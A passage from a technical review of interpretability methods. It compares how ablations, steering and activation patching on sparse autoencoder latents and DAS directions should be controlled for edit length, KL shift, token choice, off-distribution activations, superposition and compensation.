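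Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict the error in the direction estimate. Ablating the bright-event latent now had a clear effect, multiplying one plus the predicted error in degrees by about 1.36. The latent's direction, activity and label were the same in both experiments, so none of them could have predicted both results. Researchers therefore need to decide which output to explain before choosing latents to test.

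### Using gradients to choose what to test

This limitation applies to any score computed only from activations and outputs on ordinary inputs. Suppose $h_2 = 3$ on every input in a dataset, and compare two networks:

$$L = h_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L' = h_1 + 5(h_2 - 3)$$

$L$ and $L'$ give the same output on every input, so every such score is the same for both. But raising $h_2$ by 1 leaves $L$ unchanged and raises $L'$ by 5. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves more generally that, without assumptions restricting how the network might respond, the data cannot determine the effect of an intervention whose average change lies outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. The paper's prompt groups were an extreme case because each had at most 11 prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions.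 More varied prompts would cover more directions.

Someone with access to the network can use its gradient instead. If $F$ is the output and $\Delta(h)$ the planned change to the activation, the expected effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big]$$

which takes one backward pass per prompt. In four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Predictions from linear probes were right in only 17–35%. That is worse than guessing, perhaps because the probes read only the last token and so predicted no change for latents that fire earlier.

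In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that ranked first on an activation-based score barely changed that probability, while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the results, but latents selected by gradient also had larger average effects on new prompts than those selected by correlation or probe weights.

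Gradients are therefore a better way to shortlist features, though they are exact only for very small changes. They also do not show whether the network normally uses a direction. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, the gradient predicts the misleading patch's effect exactly, even though the effect comes entirely through a dormant pathway.

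## What must be held equal when two interventions are compared

A gradient can suggest which latents to test, but finding out whether one latent matters more than another requires comparing at least two interventions. These usually differ in more than direction. One may make a larger change to the activations, affect more token positions or disturb the output more overall, and any of these can be mistaken for a difference between features.

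### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE rebuilds an activation only approximately, so $h = \hat h + e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error. Suppose an experimenter ablates latent $i$ by running the network on the edited reconstruction:

$$h' = \hat h - z_i d_i = h - e - z_i d_i$$

Replacing $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat h$ minus a latent's contribution deletes the reconstruction error along with the latent. The usual ablation formula subtracts from $h$ instead, so it deletes only the latent. Templeton and colleagues also left the error term unchanged when they clamped latents in Claude, editing only the reconstruction.

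Reconstruction errors can degrade a model as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%, according to a finding by Gao and colleagues cited in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In GPT-2 Small, Lee and Heimersheim found that substituting the reconstruction for the activation changed predictions much more than a perturbation of the same length in a uniformly random direction. The change was about as large as that from a random perturbation with the covariance of real activations, though this varied between layers. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm, so the error is not random noise.

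If an experimenter substitutes reconstructions from two SAEs, the worse SAE may seem to have the more important latents, because the effect of its larger reconstruction error is counted as part of the ablation's effect. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one would avoid this, but it would test the latent in a damaged model. Keeping the error also has a drawback, because part of the concept may be in the error, which the ablation doesn't change. Marks and colleagues' circuits did much worse without their error nodes.

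The special token at the start of each text needs separate treatment because SAEs often reconstruct it badly. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.44 between activation and reconstruction at that token, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. Including that one position lowered the explained variance of a released Gemma dictionary from 0.863 to −3.5, which made a good dictionary look far worse than predicting the mean. These figures measure reconstruction, but an experimenter who substitutes reconstructions at every position would introduce the same error into the intervention. Guo and colleagues leave the first position out of their ablations.

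### Length, frequency and the number of latents

Adding a longer vector to the activations usually changes the output more, and if the vector is long enough, even a random direction can appear to work. Whether a vector is long depends on the layer and the model, because typical activation lengths differ. *How Far Can You Steer?* therefore reports the length of each added vector as a fraction of the average activation length at its layer.

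In ablation, the latent's activation $z_i$ sets the length of the edit. If the decoder direction has length one, the edit to the model's activation has length exactly $z_i$, so strongly firing latents get longer edits. Latents that fire more often also tend to fire more strongly. In Noël's measurements, the median edit length was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Ablating a frequent latent everywhere also changes more positions, so groups of latents need to be matched on how often they fire.

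Correcting for the length of the edit can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with latents of similar frequency in an untrained, random one. Measured by KL divergence, the trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones. When each KL was divided by the length of the edit, the ratio was 1.69. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded 1. Noël recommends the second measure, but I think the two measure different things. Raw KL measures how much a latent contributes at its normal strength, and KL per unit of length measures how sensitive the network is to the latent's direction. A network may use a feature heavily by writing it strongly, and dividing by length removes that contribution.

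Dividing the effect by the length of the push afterwards also assumes that the effect grows in proportion to length. For small pushes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the KL and doubles the KL per unit of length.

When effects are divided by the size of the intervention, the measure of size can also determine which intervention looks stronger. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) reports an example from a model of EEG brain recordings. Filtering out alpha waves, a band of brain rhythms, had 7.33 times the effect of a sham filter on how often SAE latents fired, averaged over 27 configurations. When both filters distorted the signal equally, the ratio fell to 1.42. Dividing the original effects by the change in the signal gave a ratio of 1.32, but dividing them by the spectral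 energy removed gave 0.28, which made the alpha filter look weaker than the sham.

Combining several latents makes the steering vector longer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered with three nearly perpendicular latents at once. With a coefficient of 10 on each, the combined vector had a length of 17.9, compared with 10 for a single latent. Using all three had a clear advantage in three models when the coefficients were equal, but this advantage only partly held when the lengths were equal.

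The number of latents active per token matters even when the experimenter ablates only one. Noël trained one dictionary with 41 active latents per token and others with 82. Each of the 41 contributes more to the reconstruction, so ablating one removes more. Ablations in dictionaries with free decoders had up to 2.30 times the effect of ablations in those with partly frozen decoders when Noël included the dictionary with 41 active latents, and at most 1.62 times without it.

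### The shift in the output, and its sign

Two edits of equal length can have very different effects. In Guo and colleagues' example about the language of Turkey, the ablation that barely changed the answer was four times as long as the one that raised the answer's probability.

Luo and colleagues therefore match interventions by how far they move the model's predictions. For a small push of length $c$ along a unit vector $v$, the KL divergence is approximately

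$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. The push changes a behaviour score $s$ by about $c\,(v \cdot \nabla s)$. Solving for $c$ and substituting gives

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v \cdot \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

Two directions of equal length may differ by a factor of 100 in $v^\top F v$, and so in how much they disturb the predictions. If $\kappa$ is held equal, a direction does better only if more of its shift in the output goes towards the behaviour. Luo and colleagues set $c$ for each direction on neutral prompts, before looking at the behaviour they want to test.

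For a small push of size $c$, KL scales with $c^2$, so it doesn't show the push's sign. Bal's first steering code always pushed in the positive direction, even though the matching had ignored signs. In one check, the latent pointed the opposite way, so the push moved the output into the range where ReLU returns zero, and a real effect was measured as exactly 0.0.

Averaging signed changes can also understate an intervention's effect. In 46% of Noël's measurements, ablating a latent made the model's most likely token more likely, so much of the effect would cancel out.

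The reversed direction is a useful control because it has the same length and, for small pushes, produces about the same KL. Luo and colleagues' direction raised their logit difference by 4.23, and its reverse lowered it by 3.90. Uniform random directions at the same KL raised it by 1.12 on average. The effect depends on direction, but roughly a quarter of it could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

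### One group of latents, two sets of activities

These controls can disagree even when the dictionary and the chosen latents stay fixed. An SAE's directions overlap, so different sets of latent activities can rebuild the same activation about equally well. Each set is called a code. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, compared the code from an SAE's own encoder with one that they fitted by nonnegative least squares:

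$$\min_{u \ge 0}\ \|D_S u - (h - b_{\mathrm{dec}})\|^2$$

$D_S$ contains the decoder directions of only the latents that the encoder switched on, so the refit can change those latents' activities but cannot switch on any others.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and a fixed group $G$ of 12 latents for subject-verb agreement. The model read the beginning of a sentence with a singular or plural subject, followed by a potentially distracting noun, and had to choose between "is" and "are". Zhang and colleagues patched the group's activities from a sentence A into a sentence B whose subject had the other number:

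$$v_t = \sum_{i \in G} (z^A_{t,i} - z^B_{t,i})\,d_i, \qquad h'_{B,t} = h_{B,t} + \alpha\, v_t$$

Here $t$ is the token position. The patch adds only the difference between the two sentences, which keeps B's reconstruction error and all its other latents. The encoder's patch $v^E$ always has $\alpha = 1$. For the refitted patch $v$, they set $\alpha$ in four ways:

- **Total norm:** $\alpha = \|v^E\| / \|v\|$, with the vectors from all positions joined into one.
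- **Norm per position:** $\alpha_t = \|v^E_t\| / \|v_t\|$, calculated separately at each position.
- **Full-output KL:** the $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 at which $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_{\alpha v}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_{v^E})$, where $P_0$ is the model's prediction without a patch.
- **KL without the answers:** the same, after deleting "is" and "are" from every distribution and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

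Let $m$ be the logit of B's answer minus the logit of A's answer. The effect of a patch is $m_{\text{before}} - m_{\text{after}}$, and the gap is the absolute difference between the effects of the refitted patch and the encoder's patch. A transfer occurs when the patch makes A's answer outrank B's. The encoder's patch produced 175 transfers on 304 inputs.

| How the refitted patch was scaled | Mean gap (logits) | Transfers lost | Transfers gained |
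|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 0.213 | 3 | 9 |
| Total norm | 0.181 | 11 | 1 |
| Norm per position | 0.134 | 10 | 2 |
| Full-output KL | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| KL without the answers | 0.029 | 2 | 0 |

An experimenter using total-norm matching would conclude that changing the code destroys 11 of the 175 transfers, but with full-output KL matching the same code preserves all of them. Matching by norm mostly turned gains into losses and did not reduce the number of disagreements, which is 12 with either norm control and 12 without scaling.

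The gaps are small compared with the effects. In an earlier set of sentences for the same model and latents, the encoder's patch had a median effect of 3.33 logits. A small gap changes whether a transfer succeeds only when the two answers end up nearly tied. In one case that Zhang and colleagues picked afterwards as an illustration, the model favoured "is" by 4.92 logits before patching. The encoder's patch left "are" ahead by 0.23, the norm-matched patch left "is" ahead by 0.03, and the KL-matched patch left "are" ahead by 0.21.

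Patches of equal length can still differ by much more. For Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues searched for codes whose patches matched the encoder's in length at every position but pointed as far away from them as possible, without worsening the reconstruction. KL matching succeeded on 478 of 504 inputs, where it reduced the mean gap from 0.752 to 0.028 logits. The other 26 started with a mean gap of 1.975 logits, so leaving them out would hide the hardest cases.

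The controls ranked differently on another task, in which Gemma-2-2B had to choose between "himself" and "herself" after phrases such as "The female [occupation] beside the [object] could admire". On the 24 inputs that all three controls could match, matching the norm at each position left the smallest mean gap, 0.012 logits, against 0.047 for full-output KL and 0.085 for total norm. The refitted patches pointed in almost the same direction as the encoder's (cosine similarity near 0.998) but distributed their norm differently across positions, which a single coefficient cannot correct. The ranking is tentative because it rests on only 24 inputs. The model and the latents also changed along with the task, so it is unclear which change caused the reversal.

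The two codes can both be wrong even when the gap between them is small. To qualify for the comparison, the refitted code must reconstruct the activation at least as well as the encoder's code does. But the encoder only estimates how active each latent is, and if an estimate is wrong, a refitted code that agrees with it is wrong too. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat agreement with the encoder as a measure of consistency, not correctness.

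### What matching the output can remove

Matching on KL can also erase the effect being tested. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" the remaining 0.2. One patch lowers "is" to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.193. A weaker patch lowers it to 0.65, a divergence of 0.054. If an experimenter strengthens the weaker patch until its KL reaches 0.193, it also lowers "is" to 0.5, so the matching itself has removed the difference between the patches.

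Real models spread some probability over other words, so the problem is usually less severe. Let $p_A$ be the total probability of the two answers before the patch. The full divergence splits into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = K_M + p_A K_A + (1 - p_A) K_R$$

$K_M$ measures the change in the answers' total probability, $p_A$. $K_A$ measures the change in how that probability is divided among the answers, and $K_R$ measures the same kind of change among all other tokens. If $p_A$ stays close to 1, matching the full KL nearly fixes $K_A$, the quantity the experiment is meant to measure.

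Excluding the answers means matching $K_R$ alone. For subject-verb agreement this still left a small gap, so the good result there did not depend entirely on looking at the answers, though related words can carry much of the same information. For gender, the control raised the mean gap from 0.089 to 0.139 logits on 40 inputs, all successfully matched. The changes in the balance between "himself" and "herself" became less alike even though the changes among other words became more alike.

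Matching interventions on full-output KL doesn't remove every difference between them, though. Zhang and colleagues weakened an intervention on a group of agreement latents until its KL matched that of an intervention on a random group of six latents. At a KL of about 0.001, the agreement group had a mean effect of 0.730 logits, compared with 0.098 for the random group. This supports some specificity at low strength, but the comparison used only one random group and the 25 of 34 inputs that they could match. Neither intervention changed which answer was ahead.

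Choosing the intervention strength on a separate set of inputs avoids fitting it to the test outputs, but gives much looser agreement. For the unusual codes in Gemma-2-9B, a single coefficient chosen on other sentences lowered the mean gap from 0.876 to 0.704 logits, but increased the gap on 216 of 346 inputs. Choosing a coefficient for each input based on its own output lowered the mean gap to 0.046 logits. Some of that advantage comes from having a separate coefficient for each input, since even the best shared coefficient tested, chosen using the test outputs, left a mean gap of 0.571 logits.

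To test whether one feature affects a behaviour more than another, I would therefore match KL on neutral prompts, as Luo and colleagues do. Matching on the test outputs is better for finding what differences remain when the overall shift is the same. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses both length-matched and KL-matched controls, which makes it easier to see whether a result depends on the choice of control.

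### Measuring at the same tokens

Interventions of equal strength are comparable only if their effects are measured at the same places in the text. A latent may fire on hundreds of tokens, and experimenters commonly measure its effect on the token where it fires most strongly, which depends on the dictionary. Suppose that in each of two dictionaries, ablating a latent has an effect of 0.1 on one token and 0.5 on another. If the latent peaks on a different one of these tokens in each dictionary, the measured effect will be 0.1 for one dictionary and 0.5 for the other.

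To find out how often this happens, Noël trained six TopK SAEs from the same random starting point, so each latent began with the same direction in all six. One had a freely trained decoder and the standard settings. Two kept the decoder close to its starting point, one more strictly than the other. The other three used a lower learning rate, fewer active latents or a different order of training text.

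On Gemma-2-2B, two of these dictionaries had the same strongest token for only 13.9% of latents, compared with 3.5% expected from picking at random among the tokens where the latent fires. On Gemma-3-1B, the agreement was 11.3%. Using more text lowered the agreement because there were more tokens to choose from.

Noël then modelled the effect of ablating latent $l$ in dictionary $a$ at token $t$ as

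$$y_{lat} = \mu + L_l + A_a + (LA)_{la} + \varepsilon_{lat}$$

$L_l$ is the latent's average tendency, $A_a$ is the dictionary's, and $\varepsilon_{lat}$ is the variation that remains between tokens. The interaction $(LA)_{la}$ is how much the dictionaries differ on a particular latent. When each dictionary used its own strongest tokens, the interaction accounted for 7.6% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% on Gemma-3-1B. When Noël measured the same latents at tokens shared by all six dictionaries, its share fell to 0.0% and 2.4%, so most of the apparent difference between dictionaries came from measuring them at different tokens.

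The 0.0% means too small to detect, since the method sets negative estimates to zero. The result also depends somewhat on the rule for choosing shared tokens. Noël's main rule favours tokens where the latent fires strongly in every dictionary, which are also where the dictionaries are least likely to differ. A less selective rule left Gemma-2-2B at 0.0% but raised Gemma-3-1B to 6.3%. Both rules leave out latents that do not fire on enough shared tokens, and the dictionaries were trained on only 12 million tokens.

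The mismatch itself also occurs in fully trained dictionaries. Noël matched latents between six released Gemma Scope SAEs by the similarity of their decoder directions. The matched latents had the same strongest token in 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. In one pair, even latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9 had the same strongest token only 60% of the time.

Testing both interventions at the same token makes the comparison fair, but one token is a poor summary of a latent. In an earlier breakdown for Gemma-2-2B, where each dictionary used its own tokens, differences between tokens for the same latent and dictionary accounted for 67.4% of the variance. The token's position in the text, the strength of the latent's activity there and the rank of that activity together explained only 0.5% of those differences, so adjusting for these factors would remove little of the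 variation. Noël suggests that it may be better to report the distribution of effects over the tokens where a latent fires, or an average weighted by its activity.

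## Whether the intervention creates the effect it measures

Matching two interventions doesn't help if the intervention itself creates part of the effect. One warning sign is that a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than the whole activation does. For example, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted in GPT-2 Small had a larger effect than the entire residual stream. Tigges and colleagues used DAS to train a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b, at a site where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of this excess to the way DAS trains its directions.

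### When a part does more than the whole

Let $\Delta = h_A - h_B$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Ignoring curvature, adding a small vector $v$ to the activation changes the output by $w \cdot v$. A patch along the unit vector $d$ adds $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

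For any complete set of perpendicular unit vectors $d_1, \dots, d_n$, these effects add up to the effect of whole-state patching:

$$\sum_i e(d_i) = w \cdot \Delta$$

One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others moves the output the opposite way. It doesn't have to isolate the concept any better than they do.

In the three-unit network with output weights $w = (0, 2, 1)$, changing the input from 1 to 5 changes the hidden state by $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$. The network is linear, so the formulas are exact.

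| Patched | Effect on the output | Effect of patching the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 4 | – |
| (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 4 | 0 |
| (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) | 8.3 | −4.3 |

The last row is the best that any single direction can do. It lies halfway between the directions of $w$ and $\Delta$, and its effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(4 + \sqrt{160}\big) \approx 8.3$$

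This patch sets the second unit, which is zero on every ordinary input, to about 2.5. The unit has an output weight of 2, so it contributes 5.1 of the 8.3. Patching the rest of the state would return the unit to zero, which is why the rest has a negative effect.

If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, patching the best direction has $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of patching the whole activation. The angle is 72° in the toy network. In language models, on tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median of 79.7° at the readout, the final activation from which the model computes its answer. At that angle, patching a single direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching exactly along $w$ or $\Delta$ has no more effect than patching the whole activation, so patching along a difference of means, which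 approximates $\Delta$, should have little extra effect.

### Changing only the training objective

The cross-entropy loss in DAS keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so it rewards a larger effect even after the patch has matched the source input's own effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using 90 tasks. They began at the readout, where whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the input.

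When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the input's effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the input's, depending on the model. A second set of directions had the same starting points but was trained with a squared error that was smallest when the patch matched the input's effect. These directions came within a median of 3.0% of that effect. A direction trained to have a particular effect will tend to have it, so this is no evidence that the squared error finds a truer feature. But it does mean that the size of a learned effect partly reflects the experimenter's choice of training objective.

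Another possible explanation is that the activation may contain a second feature that opposes the first, in which case whole-state patching copies both features and a good direction copies only one. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on subject-verb agreement tasks, where the original sentence pairs changed the noun as well as its number. When only the number changed, DAS still exceeded whole-state patching in all 84 cases. They concede that these pairs cannot separate number from other properties of the plural form, so the experiment doesn't rule out every opposing feature.

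The excess also appears inside the network. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations tested, each a region of the sentence at one layer. Much of this excess came through attention, because a patch can make the last token attend more to the patched position than it would after an ordinary change of input. Keeping all later attention patterns as they were in the base run removed 58% of the total excess, but only about 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching.

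### Comparing a learned effect with the whole state

The result changes how to read CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods on 29 grammatical tasks by the size of their effects. DAS comes first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affects 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, difference of means and probes came close to whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS stayed above it. At the regions where DAS did best, its entire lead in the benchmark came from exceeding whole-state patching, so it had not found better regions.

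Their re-run of the sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b was less conclusive. It scored 114.7%, but the interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the published score of 109.8% may not reflect a real excess over 100%.

They recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect $e$:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Since a site may matter only in combination with another, also measure what it adds to a patch of one other region in the same layer. Call the larger value $G^*$.
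2. Report $e/G^*$. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If $G^*$ is not reliably above zero, do not treat $e$ as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also suggest repeating the patch with attention frozen. The table shows the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a short review that calls a movie "sweet" and says the reviewer "cherished" it. Each effect is given as a multiple of the effect of replacing the input.

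| Patched position | DAS | $G^*$ | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

At "cherished" in layer 10, whole-state patching has only about a ninth of the effect that DAS has, although the DAS result alone would suggest that the layer holds most of the sentiment there. The third row is typical of the 4,300 locations where DAS had an effect and $G^*$ was not reliably positive. Most effects at these locations were small, with a median of 0.04.

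The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is right, so the misleading direction in the toy network passes it. A ratio below 1 does not count against a direction either, because $G^*$ may include an effect that the site has only together with another region. For SAEs, whole-state patching is still a useful reference, but the effects of individual latents need not add up to the whole-state effect because their decoder directions overlap. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test steering or ablation.

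### Activations that no input produces

Grant and colleagues measured how far interventions push activations outside their natural range. They used the ordinary distance between each activation and its edited version, and the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. Their baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations. Difference-of-means patching, SAE reconstruction and DAS all produced larger distances.

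Some divergence is almost unavoidable. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, the patched activation is $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $1.41r$ from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that patching can also produce activations outside the natural region for nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates.

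Divergence is harmless to a claim about behaviour if later layers ignore it. Formally, if $\psi$ is the function that the later layers compute and $X$ is the set of activations under study, a change $v$ is harmless when

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

An intervention can push activations away from their natural distribution without doing harm. Later layers might depend only on the sign of a coordinate, in which case a patch that changes its value from 8 to 3 won't change the answer, though it may create a combination that never occurs naturally. This divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in contexts that the experiment left out. Even a change that cancels out in a layer's total output could mislead someone studying the individual weights.

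One proposed safeguard is to move the edited activation to the nearest weighted average of natural activations. In Grant and colleagues' small network, this removed the change to class A, and they concluded that divergence had caused the original effect. But the corrected activation lay exactly halfway between the two natural class-A activations, and the network does not put that midpoint in class A. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, so losing the effect is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems.

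Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In synthetic data, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the Earth Mover's Distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes absent from the training data.

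Lower divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. A patch along one direction never adds a vector longer than $\Delta$, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found effects from such patches at sites where whole-state patching had no effect.

### Edits that spill over onto other features

Superposition creates a different problem. If features overlap, changing one also changes how strongly others seem to be present, and some of the measured effect may belong to them. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analysed this in a simple model with $m$ features, whose unit directions $f_j$ form the columns of a matrix $F$. The activation is $h = Fa$, where $a$ holds the features' activities, and later layers read feature $k$ as $f_k \cdot h$. Raising feature $j$ by $\delta$ then changes the reading of feature $k$ by

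$$\delta\,(f_k \cdot f_j)$$

With a cosine similarity of 0.1, raising one feature by 10 raises the reading of the other by 1.

Their theorem limits the total damage. Let $\hat Y_j$ be the model's output probabilities after an edit to feature $j$, and $Y_j$ the probabilities if later layers read every feature's activity without interference. Let $\mu$, the dictionary's coherence, be the average of $(f_j \cdot f_k)^2$ over all pairs of different features. Then

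$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbb{E}\|Y_j - \hat Y_j\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\|(F^\top F - I)a\|^2 + \delta^2 (m-1)\mu\Big)$$

where $A$ is the matrix that turns feature readings into the output and $\|A\|$ is the most it can stretch a vector. The first term in the brackets is interference that was there before the edit, and the second is what the edit adds.

Making the directions more orthogonal can reduce the second term only so far. When there are more features than coordinates, the Welch bound implies that $(m-1)\mu$ is at least $m/n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. This is about 27 for 65,536 latents in the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma 2 2B. The squared changes in all the other readings then add up to at least 27 times the squared edit on average, although a typical single reading changes by only about 2% of the edit. This linear model leaves out thresholds,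 which may filter out many of these small changes in a real network.

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlapping decoder directions. They froze each decoder and then fine-tuned the language model with it in place. In 30 maths problems about men, they replaced the latent for one first name with the latent for another, using every ordered pair of twelve names, which gave 3,960 tests. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while accuracy on the problems stayed about the same.

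Spillover may not fall when more names come through. The overlap between the original and edited answers rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 with the strongest penalty, and fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the weaker ones. Stable maths accuracy is also a lenient test because the person's name has no bearing on the sum. Miller and colleagues retrained the model, so the results suggest that one can build a model with more separable features, but not that an ordinary SAE's edits are isolated in an unmodified model.

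### Too much freedom in the mapping

Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible alignment can match any network to any algorithm. The proof assumes that different inputs always give different activations, and that every possible output has an activation that produces it. The alignment can then work like a lookup table. It identifies both inputs from their activations, finds the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and writes an activation that produces this answer. The algorithm's intermediate steps may therefore exist only in the alignment, not in the network.

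This also happens in practice. On the object-comparison task from the original DAS experiments, nonlinear alignments reached over 80% IIA with a randomly initialised network. Sutter and colleagues also aligned an algorithm for indirect-object identification with versions of Pythia that are too small to do the task, but the alignment failed on names that were not in the training sentences. A test set that reuses the training names can miss this failure, so the test data should contain new entities as well as new sentences.

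As Pythia-410M trained, simpler and simpler nonlinear maps reached perfect IIA, while linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. This gives some reason to prefer linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps the researcher allows, but they point out that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Effects can still be inflated when the map is restricted to rotations, as with single-direction DAS.

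Even without a flexible map, researchers have many parts of a network to choose from when matching it to an algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes an exhaustive search of a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The search found 85 subnetworks that did the task perfectly by themselves, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. A second search started from just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

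Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. These networks are tiny, so it is unclear how the counts carry over to language models. The paper concedes that having several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control behaviour. Having several is a problem for someone who wants to know which variables the network actually computes.

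The amount of searching matters in a feature test, because a direction fixed before any intervention is less likely to overfit the test than one chosen for its measured effects. An SAE's dictionary is fixed beforehand, but choosing the best of 65,536 latents after seeing their effects is also a search, so the chosen latent needs to be tested on fresh data.

### Compensation can hide an effect

All these problems can make a feature look more important than it is. Ablation can also make a feature look less important, because other components may compensate for what it removes. Suppose a feature adds 4 to a logit difference, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the feature removes both contributions, so the logit difference falls by only 2.

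This result underestimates the feature's effect if the later component is a backup that adds 2 only after the ablation, because the feature was contributing 4 during normal operation. If the component instead always subtracts half of the feature's contribution, then 2 is the feature's correct net effect, even though its direct contribution is 4.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response is usually present all along. They studied true-or-false judgements in four language models, where one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the answer. Instead of only removing these neurons' signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). They then measured the contribution of each later component $r$ and fitted a straight line:

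$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes the signal. The response of a backup that switches on only after damage should instead stay flat until the signal is weak enough. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91.

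This is good evidence against a sudden switch for these components, although other smooth curves might fit as well. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion that oppose the signal may not be typical.

Opposition from later components also complicates the comparison with whole-state patching. Once a later component has written its opposing response into the residual stream, replacing the whole activation copies both the signal and the response. Patching a direction that carries only the signal would then have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, for a reason unrelated to how the direction was trained.

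Other evidence suggests that models compensate in more than one way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. These attention heads retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more of them were removed, heads that normally suppress copied words did so less, much as we would expect from a standing response. Backup heads also contributed more, but not when the experimenters removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to them. The backup heads must therefore have responded to changes that reached them by other routes.

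In a vision model, the amount of compensation after a block was ablated depended on the block's content, not on the size of the change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found this by comparing block ablations with perturbations of the same size and position that were unrelated to what the block computed.

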